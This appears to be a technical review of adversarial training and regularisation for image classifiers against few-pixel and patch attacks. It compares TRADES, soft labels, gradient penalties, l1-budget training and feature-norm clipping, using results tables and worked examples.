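The TRADES loss improves both clean and robust accuracy when training uses the stronger attack. If training uses PGD₀ instead, the loss mainly improves clean accuracy, and robust accuracy at 20 pixels stays below 5%. How much the KL term helps depends on how strong the training perturbations are.

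These networks also show signs of gradient masking. Two of the three attacks in sAA are versions of Sparse-PGD, the attack used in training. At 20 pixels, they leave sTRADES with 84.6% and 81.7% accuracy, while Sparse-RS, a gradient-free random search, leaves it with 61.8%. For sAT the gap is about 40 points. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* finds that on both networks the gradient tends to rank candidate pixels in the wrong order.

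### Entropy terms and soft labels

The confidence penalty subtracts a multiple of the output's entropy from the loss, which penalises overconfident predictions. Label smoothing instead changes the target by taking a share s of the probability from the true class and spreading it evenly over all K classes.

*Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017) shows that label smoothing and the confidence penalty are closely related. Both amount to adding a multiple of a KL divergence between the model's output distribution q and the uniform distribution u to the loss. Label smoothing uses D(u‖q), and the confidence penalty uses D(q‖u). The direction matters most for classes with low predicted probability, because D(u‖q) grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero, while D(q‖u) never exceeds ln K for K classes, which is 2.30 for ten.

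In a two-class problem, let q be the probability of the true class. The table shows how each method changes the derivative of the loss with respect to that class's logit.

| Loss | Derivative | Value at q = 0.9 | Training stops raising q at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label | q − 1 | −0.1 | 1 |
| Label smoothing, s = 0.2 | q − 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Confidence penalty, weight 0.5 | q − 1 + 0.5 q(1 − q) ln[q/(1 − q)] | −0.001 | about 0.9 |

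Another way to soften labels is to use the network's own record. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, borrow this from a method called self-adaptive training. Halfway through training, the program starts to update the label of each image after every pass through the data:

$$t\leftarrow 0.9\,t+0.1\,q .$$

If the network keeps giving the true class a probability of 0.7, that class's share of the label falls from 1 to 0.97 after one update, 0.80 after ten and 0.70 after fifty. The derivative q − t shrinks from −0.3 to almost zero, so training stops pushing the probability towards 1 for an image the network does not classify confidently. The image's weight in the loss also falls, in proportion to the largest entry in its label. Label smoothing, by contrast, gives every image of a class the same label.

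### When low confidence only hides the gradient

A classifier can become less confident without becoming more robust. In the two-class example, halving all the logits of a trained network changes a probability of 0.9 to 0.75 and one of 0.4 to 0.45. The entropy rises, but every prediction stays the same, with or without an attack. Training with an entropy term can therefore raise entropy without moving any decision boundary.

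Early results for label smoothing looked good. Goibert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, reported better accuracy under four gradient-based attacks, without extra computation during training. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that label smoothing defeated most gradient-based attacks and gave higher robust accuracy than most accepted defences, but concluded that this robustness was not stable. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) describes a defence built to mask gradients, which combines label smoothing with one-step adversarial training and a larger random starting point for the attack. It attributes the defence's inflated robustness to a loss that is smooth only close to the training images.

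In adversarial training, the effect of label smoothing seems to depend on the amount of smoothing and the data. *Guidance Through Surrogate* cites earlier work in which moderate smoothing helped and excessive smoothing hurt. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that robustness fell when smoothing was applied to extra images labelled by another classifier. All this evidence comes from dense attacks.

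TRADES can mask gradients too. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100 with settings that differed only in the random seed. One network kept 24.4% accuracy under a 10-step gradient attack and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another kept 28.7% under the gradient attack but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. Most of the difference came from AutoAttack's gradient-free random search.

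Li and colleagues repeated each setting ten times and counted a network as unstable if its accuracy was at least eight points higher under the gradient attack than under the random search. With a batch size of 256, all ten networks were unstable at β = 1, seven at β = 3 and none at β = 6. Smaller batches made the problem more common. Their explanation is that both the attack and the training step work on the gap between two predictions, without using the label, so the network can reduce the penalty by making the attack's search fail. In some passes through the data, an unstable network classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones.

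*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) is one of the few papers that test low confidence against localised changes. Its method trains the network to be unsure about attacked images, so that a confidence threshold can reject them. The tests used MNIST digits with 15 changed pixels, and frames, in which the attacker controls the border of the image. The table gives error rates under attack, with the threshold set to keep 99% of the clean images that the network classifies correctly.

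| Attack and training | Error without rejection | Error with rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 15 pixels, ordinary training | 99.1 | 92.3 |
| 15 pixels, adversarial training | 94.3 | 13.3 |
| 15 pixels, TRADES | 86.7 | 35.1 |
| 15 pixels, low-confidence training | 83.5 | 14.5 |
| Frame, ordinary training | 92.7 | 85.0 |
| Frame, low-confidence training | 95.4 | 0.2 |

Low confidence is useful here only because the system can reject low-confidence predictions. Without rejection, the trained network still fails on most attacked images and does slightly worse than an ordinary network against frame attacks. Even with rejection, it only matches adversarial training against the 15-pixel attack.

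The confidence penalty itself does not seem to have faced a one-pixel, N-pixel or patch attack in any published test.

### Why one attack step picks the wrong pixels

To save time, Zhong and colleagues cut the attack in sAT and sTRADES from 20 steps to one. At 20 pixels under sAA, robust accuracy fell from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

The failure of one-step sAT is an example of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to withstand the weak attack used in training but no stronger one. With dense attacks, this often happens because the single step has the wrong size and jumps over damaging changes that lie closer to the clean image. Zhong and colleagues checked whether the same was true of pixel attacks by fading each one-step perturbation towards the original colours. For a network trained with a budget of 20 pixels, accuracy was:

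| Strength of the one-step change | 0% (clean) | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 100% | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.5 | 69.8 | 69.1 | 80.4 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 0.0 |

The one-step attack used in training does little damage at any strength, and at full strength it makes the network more accurate than it is on clean images. Yet sAA finds a damaging set of pixels for every image that the network classifies correctly. These pixels are almost entirely different from the ones the one-step attack selects, so the training attack is changing the wrong pixels.

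The search is difficult because there are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. A dense attacker can change every pixel, so it only has to decide whether to raise or lower each value.

A larger pixel budget during training makes the one-step attack hit more of the right pixels. But with a budget of 120 pixels, training became unstable, clean accuracy fell to 32.5%, and sAA still reduced robust accuracy to 0.0%. ATTA and GradAlign, two remedies for catastrophic overfitting under dense attacks, also resulted in 0.0% robust accuracy.

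### Why the loss is rougher

Zhong and colleagues argue that a rough loss makes the overfitting worse. The adversarial loss at weights θ is the loss under the worst perturbation for those weights. If a tiny change in the weights makes a different set of pixels the worst, the gradient can jump. For weights θ₁ and θ₂, with worst perturbations δ₁ and δ₂, they prove that

$$\|\nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1)-\nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)\|\le L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+L_{\theta x}\|\delta_1-\delta_2\|+4L_\theta .$$

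The constants describe how quickly the network's logits and their gradients can change. The first term goes to zero as the two sets of weights converge, but the second stays large if the worst pixels are in different places.

A budget of 120 pixels covers 360 colour values, so two perturbations can differ by as much as 720 in ℓ1 distance. The maximum is 193 for dense changes of up to 8/255. Zhong and colleagues give maxima of 24 and 1 for the usual ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets, but the correct values are 48 and about 55, still far below 720.

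They also compared the weight gradients from one-step and many-step attacks. The average distance between the two gradients was 15.8 for one-pixel attacks and less than 0.001 for each of the other three norms. The bound does not explain this result, because two one-pixel changes are at most 6 apart in ℓ1 distance, much closer than two dense changes can be. The comparison used four differently trained networks, and only the one trained on pixel attacks had overfitted catastrophically. Some of the roughness may therefore result from the overfitting.

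Better evidence comes from 20-step sAT, which normally stops attacking an image as soon as the network misclassifies it. When Zhong and colleagues removed this early stop, the training gradients grew much larger and the network overfitted catastrophically, even with 20 steps.

### How soft labels and a mixed loss smooth it

Two theorems support the proposed remedy. The first concerns how fast the adversarial loss can change with the weights. The limit on its slope is

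$$A_\theta=2L_\theta\sum_{i\in S_+}y_i,$$

where yᵢ is the label's share for class i and S₊ contains the classes whose probability rises between the two sets of weights. With an ordinary label the limit is 2L_θ. The probabilities always add up to 1, so they cannot all rise together, and a soft label therefore gives a lower limit.

The guaranteed improvement can be tiny. Suppose a soft label gives 0.91 to the true class and 0.01 to each of nine others. In the worst case, only one of the 0.01 classes falls, and the limit drops from 2L_θ to 1.98L_θ.

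The second theorem concerns a mixture of the clean and attacked losses:

$$L_{\text{mix}}=(1-\alpha)\,L(\theta,x)+\alpha\max_\delta L(\theta,x+\delta).$$

Mixing multiplies the perturbation-distance term by α and reduces the last term from 4L_θ to 2(1 + α)L_θ. Zhong and colleagues set α to 0.75, so the distance term falls by only a quarter. A smaller α would smooth the loss more but give less weight to the attacked images.

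*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) provides related evidence from dense attacks that the clean loss dominates the TRADES loss in the first epochs, which keeps the TRADES gradient relatively steady.

The full method, Fast-LS-ℓ₀, combines one-step sTRADES with random noise and soft labels from past predictions. The noise changes a random set of pixels, up to twice the training budget, before the attack begins. The table separates the contributions, giving robust accuracy under sAA with 20 pixels on CIFAR-10 after one-step training.

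| Added to the base method | sAT | Mixed loss | sTRADES, attack on cross-entropy | sTRADES, attack on KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 2.6 | 31.0 | 55.4 |
| Noise | 0.3 | 17.5 | 46.9 | 55.9 |
| Soft labels from past predictions | 29.3 | 30.3 | 61.4 | 59.4 |
| Both | 43.8 | 39.2 | 63.0 | 62.6 |

Mixing the losses brings almost no gain by itself. It adds one point with soft labels and subtracts 4.6 points with both soft labels and noise. Replacing the true label for the attacked image with the network's prediction on the clean image, as sTRADES does, has a much larger effect. Soft labels from past predictions then add another 30 points, and noise adds 1.6.

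Maximising the KL divergence in the attack also helps, raising plain sTRADES from 31.0% to 55.4%. Zhong and colleagues attribute the gain to better adversarial examples. Training with this attack takes longer, and the advantage disappears once training includes soft labels.

Soft labels alone do not ensure robustness. Label smoothing satisfies the first theorem as well as any other soft label, yet one-step training with it left robust accuracy at 0.0%. The theorem therefore cannot explain why labels from past predictions work. They plausibly work because they relax the target only for images the network is unsure about. The update speed also matters, since robust accuracy fell from 63.0% to 55.4% when each update replaced half of the label instead of a tenth.

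### Accuracy, time and larger images

The next table compares the full method, whose attack targets the cross-entropy loss, with 20-step training. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and its 200-pixel budget is about 0.4% of each image's pixels.

| Training | Clean | sAA | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, 20 pixels** | | | |
| sAT, 20 steps | 84.5 | 36.2 | 5 h 16 min |
| sTRADES, 20 steps | 89.8 | 61.7 | 5 h 30 min |
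| sTRADES, 20 steps, soft labels and noise | 82.2 | 65.5 | 5 h 22 min |
| Full method, one step | 82.5 | 63.0 | 50 min |
| **ImageNet-100, 200 pixels** | | | |
| sAT, 20 steps | 86.2 | 61.2 | 325 h |
| sTRADES, 20 steps | 84.8 | 75.8 | 359 h |
| sTRADES, 20 steps, soft labels and noise | 82.4 | 77.8 | 360 h |
| Full method, one step | 82.4 | 72.4 | 44 h |

On CIFAR-10, the one-step method beats 20-step sTRADES by 1.3 points of robust accuracy, about twice the variation between repeated runs, but its clean accuracy is 7.3 points lower. The soft labels and noise seem to cause this loss, because 20-step sTRADES loses about as much clean accuracy when it uses them. The one-step method's main advantage is speed. On ImageNet-100, it takes about an eighth as long as 20-step sTRADES, though its robust accuracy is 3.4 points lower.

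The method also shows less sign of gradient masking than slower competing methods. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy is 65.4% under Sparse-RS and 67.2% and 67.7% under the two gradient attacks. The soft labels do not appear to work by hiding the gradient, whereas label smoothing often does.

The choice of network can matter as much as the loss. ConvNeXt-T is a more recent convolutional network, similar in size to the standard one. Trained with one-step sTRADES and no additions, it kept 71.0% accuracy under attack, more than the standard network did with the full method. Adding soft labels and noise raised ConvNeXt-T to 78.6% and the transformer Swin-T from 43.2% to 58.9%.

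### Patches and rows

Zhong and colleagues leave patches and other structured changes to future work, but Zhong and Liu tested them with 20-step training. They extended Sparse-PGD to score the possible positions of a whole patch or row instead of single pixels. The table shows robust accuracy under the matching version of sAA, for sTRADES on CIFAR-10 and sAT on ImageNet-100.

| Attack | Pixels changed, at most | Trained on free pixels | Trained on this shape |
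|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two 3×3 patches | 18 | 46.7 | 72.3 |
| CIFAR-10, one 5×5 patch | 25 | 26.7 | 55.9 |
| ImageNet-100, two 10×10 patches | 200 | 10.0 | 35.8 |
| ImageNet-100, one 14×14 patch | 196 | 14.6 | 39.6 |

Training on free pixels gives some protection against patches, whereas an ordinarily trained network keeps only 1.7% accuracy under either CIFAR-10 attack. Training on the shape the attacker uses adds at least 25 points over training on free pixels in every row of the table. The gap is smaller when the attacker controls one complete image row in CIFAR-10, where the strongest single attack leaves 54.6% accuracy after training on free pixels and 77.3% after training on rows.

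The patch results also expose a weakness in the free-pixel figures. Two 3×3 patches change at most 18 pixels, so an attacker who may change any 20 pixels could make exactly the same changes. The robust accuracy of sTRADES at 20 free pixels therefore cannot be higher than 46.7%, although sAA measured 61.7%. On ImageNet-100 the discrepancy is far larger. Two 10×10 patches fit exactly within the 200-pixel budget and leave sAT with 10.0%, while sAA's search over free pixels left it with 61.2%. (The clean accuracies match in both cases, so these appear to be the same networks.)

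The free-pixel search evidently misses many compact patterns, especially in large images. The one-step method's 63.0% and 72.4% come from the same kind of search, and no one has published a test of patches on those networks.

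## Which norm should training penalise when the change is confined to a few pixels?

Against a one-pixel attack, training should penalise the largest effect that any single pixel can have on the loss. The best-known gradient penalties add up the effects of all pixels, which suits dense attacks. Gradient penalties avoid adversarial training's slow search for damaging pixels, but a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and an attacker who can give a pixel any colour can make a large change.

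### How much can an attack raise the loss?

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, with one entry for each colour value. A small change δ raises the loss by about

$$\sum_{i,j} g_{ij}\,\delta_{ij},$$

where i runs over pixels and j over colour channels. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of ε moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Each value contributes ε|g_ij|, so the total gain is ε‖g‖₁. With an ℓ2 limit, the gain is ε‖g‖₂. With an ℓ1 limit it is ε‖g‖∞, because the attacker spends the whole budget on the most sensitive value. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, use this pairing of norms to derive gradient penalties.

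In a pixel attack, only the colour scale limits the size of each change. A value x can rise by 1 − x or fall by x. The largest first-order gain from pixel i, which *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses to rank candidate pixels, is therefore

$$s_i=\sum_j \max\{\,g_{ij}(1-x_{ij}),\;-g_{ij}\,x_{ij}\,\}.$$

A one-pixel attack gains at most the largest sᵢ, and an N-pixel attack gains the sum of the N largest. A patch attack gains the largest sum over any window W of the patch's shape:

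$$\max_i s_i,\qquad \max_{|S|\le N}\sum_{i\in S}s_i,\qquad \max_W\sum_{i\in W}s_i .$$

None of these gains can exceed ‖g‖₁, since no value can change by more than 1, but this limit can be very loose. Suppose ‖g‖₁ = G for a CIFAR-10 image. A dense attack of 8/255 gains 0.031G. A one-pixel attack can gain up to G if one pixel accounts for the whole gradient, but no more than G/1,024 if all pixels contribute equally. The one-pixel attack may therefore be about 32 times as damaging as the dense one, or about 1/32 as damaging, even though ‖g‖₁ is the same in both cases.

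### Two models with opposite rankings

Take a 4×4 grey image in which every pixel has a brightness of 0.5, so that each can change by 0.5 in either direction. Two models have these gradients, ignoring signs:

$$\text{even}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.2&0.2&0.2\\0.2&0.2&0.2&0.2\\0.2&0.2&0.2&0.2\\0.2&0.2&0.2&0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{peaked}=\begin{pmatrix}1.0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

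| | Even | Peaked |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 norm of the gradient | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| ℓ2 norm of the gradient | 0.80 | 1.17 |
| ℓ∞ norm of the gradient | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Gain from a dense attack of 8/255 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Gain from one pixel | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Gain from a 2×2 patch | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Gain from any four pixels | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Gain from any nine pixels | 0.90 | 0.80 |

An ℓ1 penalty is smaller for the peaked model, while an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ penalty is smaller for the even one. A dense attack damages the even model twice as much as the peaked one, but a one-pixel attack damages the peaked model five times as much as the even one. The patch can cover only one of the peaked model's two sensitive pixels because they are in opposite corners.

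The ranking also depends on the pixel budget. With eight pixels, the attacker gains 0.80 from either model, and with more than eight the even model is more vulnerable. Penalising the largest sᵢ would match a one-pixel attack, but each training step would use only one pixel per image. Penalising the sum of the N largest sᵢ matches an N-pixel attack and uses more pixels in each step.

Image size affects dense and single-pixel attacks in opposite ways. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, in common networks before training, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grows with the square root of the number of input values. Going from 32×32 to 224×224 multiplies that number by 49, so the first-order gain from a dense attack rises sevenfold. If the gradient is evenly spread, the gain from one pixel falls to a seventh, while the gain from a patch covering a fixed share of the image also rises sevenfold. Simon-Gabriel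 and colleagues find that the growth in the norm persists after training but weakens with stronger regularisation.

### When the gradient misses a damaging pixel

These formulas assume that the loss changes at a constant rate as a pixel's brightness changes. Suppose the loss contains the term 5·max(0, x − 0.8) for a pixel with brightness x = 0.5. The gradient of this term is zero, so it adds nothing to a gradient penalty, and a dense attack of 8/255 cannot raise the brightness above 0.8. Turning the pixel white raises the loss by 1.0, twice the largest one-pixel gain in the table.

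*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* limits how wrong the prediction can be. If λᵢ is the fastest rate at which the gradient at pixel i changes with that pixel's colour, the predicted and actual effects differ by at most

$$\tfrac12 C\lambda_i,$$

where C is the number of colour channels. The gradient guarantees that a pixel is damaging only if its predicted gain exceeds this amount. The condition can fail badly, and on two robust ImageNet models the pixels with the largest gradients also responded least linearly.

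A dense change can have the same ℓ2 norm as a full change to one pixel, so it isn't necessarily small either. But its predicted gain is the sum of contributions from all the colour values, so an error of a given size usually matters less.

### Penalising the input gradient

An input-gradient penalty acts only during training and leaves the architecture unchanged. The program minimises

$$L(\theta,x)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x)\|$$

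on clean images. To update the weights, it has to differentiate a quantity that is itself a gradient. Drucker and LeCun proposed a version with the ℓ2 norm in 1991, under the name double backpropagation, to improve accuracy on new data.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that, for small ε, training on equal parts of the clean loss and the loss under an ℓ∞ attack has the same first-order effect as adding ε/2 times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient to the clean loss. Penalising the ℓ1 norm therefore approximates training against dense attacks and takes less computation. Their experiments suggest that training with one norm also protects against attacks limited by other norms, but they deliberately consider only changes that people can barely see.

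*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) describes earlier results with input gradient regularization as mixed and not competitive with multi-step adversarial training. Its own method avoids double backpropagation by estimating the size of the gradient from the loss at nearby points (finite differences). This made it possible to train ImageNet models in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, and the paper reports robustness competitive with standard adversarial training.

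More recent results are close to those of the best adversarial training. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained a Swin transformer on ImageNet with an ℓ1 penalty. They measured its accuracy under attack using AutoAttack with dense changes.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under 1/255 | Under 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
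| Ordinary | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8 | 72.0 | 51.6 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training, 3 steps | 77.2 | 72.5 | 56.1 | 2.94 |

The penalty lowers clean accuracy by 6.4 points, slightly less than adversarial training does, and takes 63% as long. At 4/255, its robust accuracy is 4.5 points lower than that of adversarial training.

Whether the input-gradient penalty works depends largely on the network's activation functions, which determine how each unit responds to its input. The common ReLU function has a corner at zero, while the similar GeLU function is smooth. In a ResNet-50 with ReLU, the penalty sharply reduced clean accuracy and barely improved robustness. After Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced ReLU with GeLU, the same penalty nearly matched adversarial training on both measures. A penalty that fails on an older network may therefore work on a newer one.

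All these tests use dense attacks. Reducing the gradient's ℓ1 norm also lowers the upper bound on the first-order gain from any pixel attack, but it doesn't determine how the remaining gradient is distributed.

### Adversarial training within an ℓ1 budget

Another approach, which also acts only during training, still searches for adversarial examples but replaces the pixel budget with an ℓ1 budget. Zhong and colleagues describe the ℓ1 budget as the tightest convex hull of the ℓ0 budget, meaning the smallest convex set that contains every change the ℓ0 budget allows. For example, if only one colour value may change, by up to 1, this set contains all changes with an ℓ1 norm of at most 1. A linear function has the same maximum on both sets, so to first order the replacement doesn't change the worst-case loss. The new set also suits standard gradient attacks because it is convex.

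Each value can change only within the colour scale, so an attacker must spread a large ℓ1 budget over several values. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) shows that the best first-order attack sorts the values by gradient size, then pushes each in turn to the end of the scale until the budget runs out. In an image with random brightness values, an ℓ1 budget of ε changes more than 2ε values on average. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 12 therefore changes about 25 of the 3,072 values. These could belong to anywhere from nine to 25 pixels, so the attack resembles an N-pixel attack with N in that range.

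Earlier attempts at ℓ1 training struggled partly because their attacks used less of the allowed change than they could have. After each step, they first shrank the change to fit the ℓ1 limit and then clipped the colour values to the range 0 to 1. Suppose the ℓ1 limit is 1, and a step would raise a value of 0.9 by 1 and a value of 0.1 by 0.8. Shrinking reduces the two increases to 0.6 and 0.4. Clipping then cuts the first to 0.1, leaving a total change of 0.5. The exact calculation, which applies both limits together, allows increases of 0.1 and 0.8, for a total of 0.9.

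Training with standard ℓ1 attacks led to catastrophic overfitting or to networks that resisted only changes as sparse as those the attack produced. Croce and Hein vary the number of values changed at each step, starting with a fifth of the image and narrowing the search as the attack proceeds. Training with this attack produced the highest ℓ1 robustness reported at the time.

Zhong and Liu tested networks trained with different budgets against 20-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10. All the networks in this table use the PreActResNet-18 architecture, but their training methods differ in other ways besides the budget.

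| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under sAA |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, limit 8/255 | 87.4 | 5.3 |
| ℓ2, limit 0.5 | 90.6 | 7.2 |
| ℓ1, limit 12 | 80.7 | 16.9 |
| Pixel attack, sAT | 84.5 | 36.2 |
| Pixel attack, sTRADES | 89.8 | 61.7 |

ℓ1 training gives more protection than ℓ2 or ℓ∞ training, but much less than training on pixel attacks, and it has the lowest clean accuracy in the table. A second network trained within the same ℓ1 budget had 76.2% clean and 16.8% robust accuracy. The patch results reduce the true figure for sTRADES to at most 46.7%, which is still more than twice the figure for ℓ1 training.

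The ℓ1 budget of 12 is also small compared with the test attack. Turning 20 mid-grey pixels black or white requires an ℓ1 change of 30, and turning 20 black pixels white requires 60. The budget is enough to turn only four black pixels white. Zhong and Liu did not include a network trained with a larger ℓ1 budget, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from the budget's size.

### Do ℓ1 attacks depend on a few large changes?

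An ℓ1 attack does not have to concentrate its changes. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, ran three ℓ1 attacks on ordinarily trained networks, then repeated them with a cap on the change to each colour value. In all 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, a cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the original success rate, with a median of 97%. The typical largest change fell by 80%, and the effective number of changed values nearly tripled.

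With an ℓ1 budget of 4, Croce and Hein's attack succeeded on 96.0% of images against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. It succeeded on 92.7% when no colour value could change by more than 16/255. Under that cap, an attack that uses the full budget must change at least 64 colour values, and so at least 22 pixels. On a CIFAR-100 network the cap could be as low as 2/255, where using the full budget means changing at least 170 pixels.

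ℓ1 robustness and robustness to a few pixels are therefore different properties. The ℓ1 budget allows many diffuse attacks that the pixel budget forbids, and ℓ1 training has to spend some of the network's capacity on resisting them. This may account for part of its low clean accuracy. However, Shirian and colleagues found that the effect of the cap varied more in adversarially trained networks, so the result for ordinary networks may not carry over to them.

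No norm between ℓ1 and ℓ2 is an obvious alternative. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) varied p from 1 to 2 and found the best balance between sparse and smooth changes at p = 1.3 to 1.5. But they wanted to describe attacks that people would find hard to see. They count a change as sparse if most of it falls on a few pixels, even when it slightly alters many others, and they reward smooth transitions between neighbouring pixels. An isolated white pixel is sparse but not smooth, so their optimum does not indicate the best norm for training against one-pixel attacks.

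### Do sparse gradients help or hurt?

Adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks tends to produce networks whose input gradients are close to zero for most pixels. One way to quantify this is the Hoyer measure, which for n gradient values is

$$\frac{\sqrt n-\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt n-1}.$$

The score is 0 when all values are equal in size and 1 when only one is nonzero. In the 4×4 example, the even model scores 0 and the peaked model scores 0.88.

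Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, attribute this sparsity to the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. They prove that, for two-layer networks and a variant of adversarial training similar to TRADES, training against small ℓ∞ attacks favours accurate classifiers with a low average ℓ1 norm of the gradient. In their experiments, training against ℓ∞ attacks also increased sparsity in deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Neither training against ℓ2 attacks nor weight decay increased the Hoyer measure of sparsity.

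An ℓ1 penalty could make a linear classifier more vulnerable to one-pixel attacks. Suppose two pixels are equally informative, and the classifier can give one of them a weight of 1 or each of them a weight of 0.5. The ℓ1 norm is 1 in both cases, so the penalty is the same. If one pixel is slightly more informative, the ℓ1 penalty favours using that pixel alone. An ℓ2 penalty favours sharing the weight, which reduces the ℓ2 norm from 1 to 0.71 and halves the effect of a one-pixel attack.

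Adversarial training makes the whole gradient smaller as well as sparser. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the gradient's average ℓ1 norm was 3,892 for an ordinary Swin-B transformer and 37 for an adversarially trained one. The most sensitive pixel's share of the gradient would have to grow about a hundredfold to cancel that reduction. Sparsity can even help the classifier if the largest pixel contribution stays the same, because an attacker who can change N pixels then has fewer other sensitive pixels to add.

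Zhong and Liu's results are inconclusive. Their comparison includes two pairs of networks with the same architecture and training method within each pair, one trained with ℓ∞ and the other with ℓ2. For a ResNet-18, robust accuracy at 20 pixels was 6.7% after ℓ∞ training and 4.9% after ℓ2 training. For a larger WideResNet trained with another method, it was 5.9% after ℓ∞ training and 10.2% after ℓ2 training. If sparse gradients were the main factor, the same norm should have done better in both pairs. All four networks did better than the ordinarily trained one, which scored 0.0%, so any harm from sparsity was smaller than the overall benefit of adversarial training.

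### Clipping feature norms against patches

In *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) limit a norm inside the network instead of adding a penalty to the loss. Many convolutional networks end with a grid of feature vectors, one for each region of the image, and average them before choosing a class. A successful patch produces unusually large vectors at its own position, which can dominate the average. Yu and colleagues measured the ratio of the largest change in a feature vector to the average length of the clean vectors. Under a patch attack on ResNet-50, this ratio averaged 1.05 in an early block of layers and 3.39 in the last.

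Their clipping layer shortens any vector that is much longer than average. If f is the feature vector at one position and m is the average length over all positions, the output is

$$\frac{f}{\|f\|}\,\min(\|f\|,\,\alpha m).$$

The setting α is usually between 1 and 1.2. Suppose a grid has 49 positions. At 48 of them, the vectors have length 1 and support "banana", while at the other the patch produces a vector of length 60 that supports "toaster". Without clipping, "toaster" wins 60 to 48. The average length is 2.2, so clipping with α = 1 cuts the patch's vector to 2.2, and "banana" wins 48 to 2.2.

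The limit depends on the average, though, which the patch itself raises. In this example, a vector longer than 2,304 would still outweigh the rest after one clipping layer, compared with 48 without clipping. Yu and colleagues therefore place a clipping layer after each main block of the network to reduce the patch's influence repeatedly.

The clipping layers are a fixed part of the architecture with no weights to learn, and they operate on every image during both training and use. Yu and colleagues added them to already trained networks, then ran the training data through once more to readjust the normalisation layers. Clipping increased computation in ResNet-50 by about 5%.

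The table shows accuracy with and without clipping. The attack is the patch method of Brown and colleagues, with the patch optimised against the network that includes the clipping layers.

| Network and data | Clean, without | Clean, with | Patch, without | Patch, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1 | 73.3 | 0.3 | 59.6 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 77.9 | 74.3 | 0.4 | 59.6 |
| MobileNet-V2, ImageNet | 71.6 | 65.5 | 4.7 | 49.5 |
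| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 28.1 | 54.7 |

Clipping lowers clean accuracy by 1.4 to 6.1 points. On CIFAR-10 it also gives higher accuracy under attack than an earlier form of adversarial training against patches, which kept 46.9% under the same attack. Combining the two raised accuracy under attack to 68.0%, with 91.9% clean accuracy, so they seem to correct partly different weaknesses.

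These figures apply to universal patches, which are designed to work on many images and are much weaker than patches tailored to one image. The universal patch left the undefended CIFAR-10 network with 28.1% accuracy. Zhong and Liu chose both the position and the colours for each image, and their attack left an ordinary network with 1.7% accuracy using only 25 pixels. When Yu and colleagues designed a patch for each ImageNet picture but did not choose its position, accuracy with clipping fell from 58.3% to 50.6%. A long, narrow patch of the same area reduced it to 55.4%, because its effect spread over more of the feature grid.

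Yu and colleagues do not test one-pixel attacks, and clipping may help less against them. A universal patch needs large feature vectors to outweigh the rest of the image. A one-pixel attack usually succeeds on images that the network only just classifies correctly, where a modest change in the features may be enough to change the result.

### PSNR as a loss

PSNR is a natural training target for networks that output an image, such as denoisers. If the loss is minus the PSNR, training reduces the logarithm of the mean squared error, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

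$$\frac{10}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\text{MSE}}{\text{MSE}} .$$

For a single image, this points in the same direction as the gradient of the MSE. Across several images, dividing by the MSE gives more weight to the images that the network already reproduces well. An image at 40 dB has a hundredth of the MSE of an image at 20 dB, so a given change in its MSE counts a hundred times as much.

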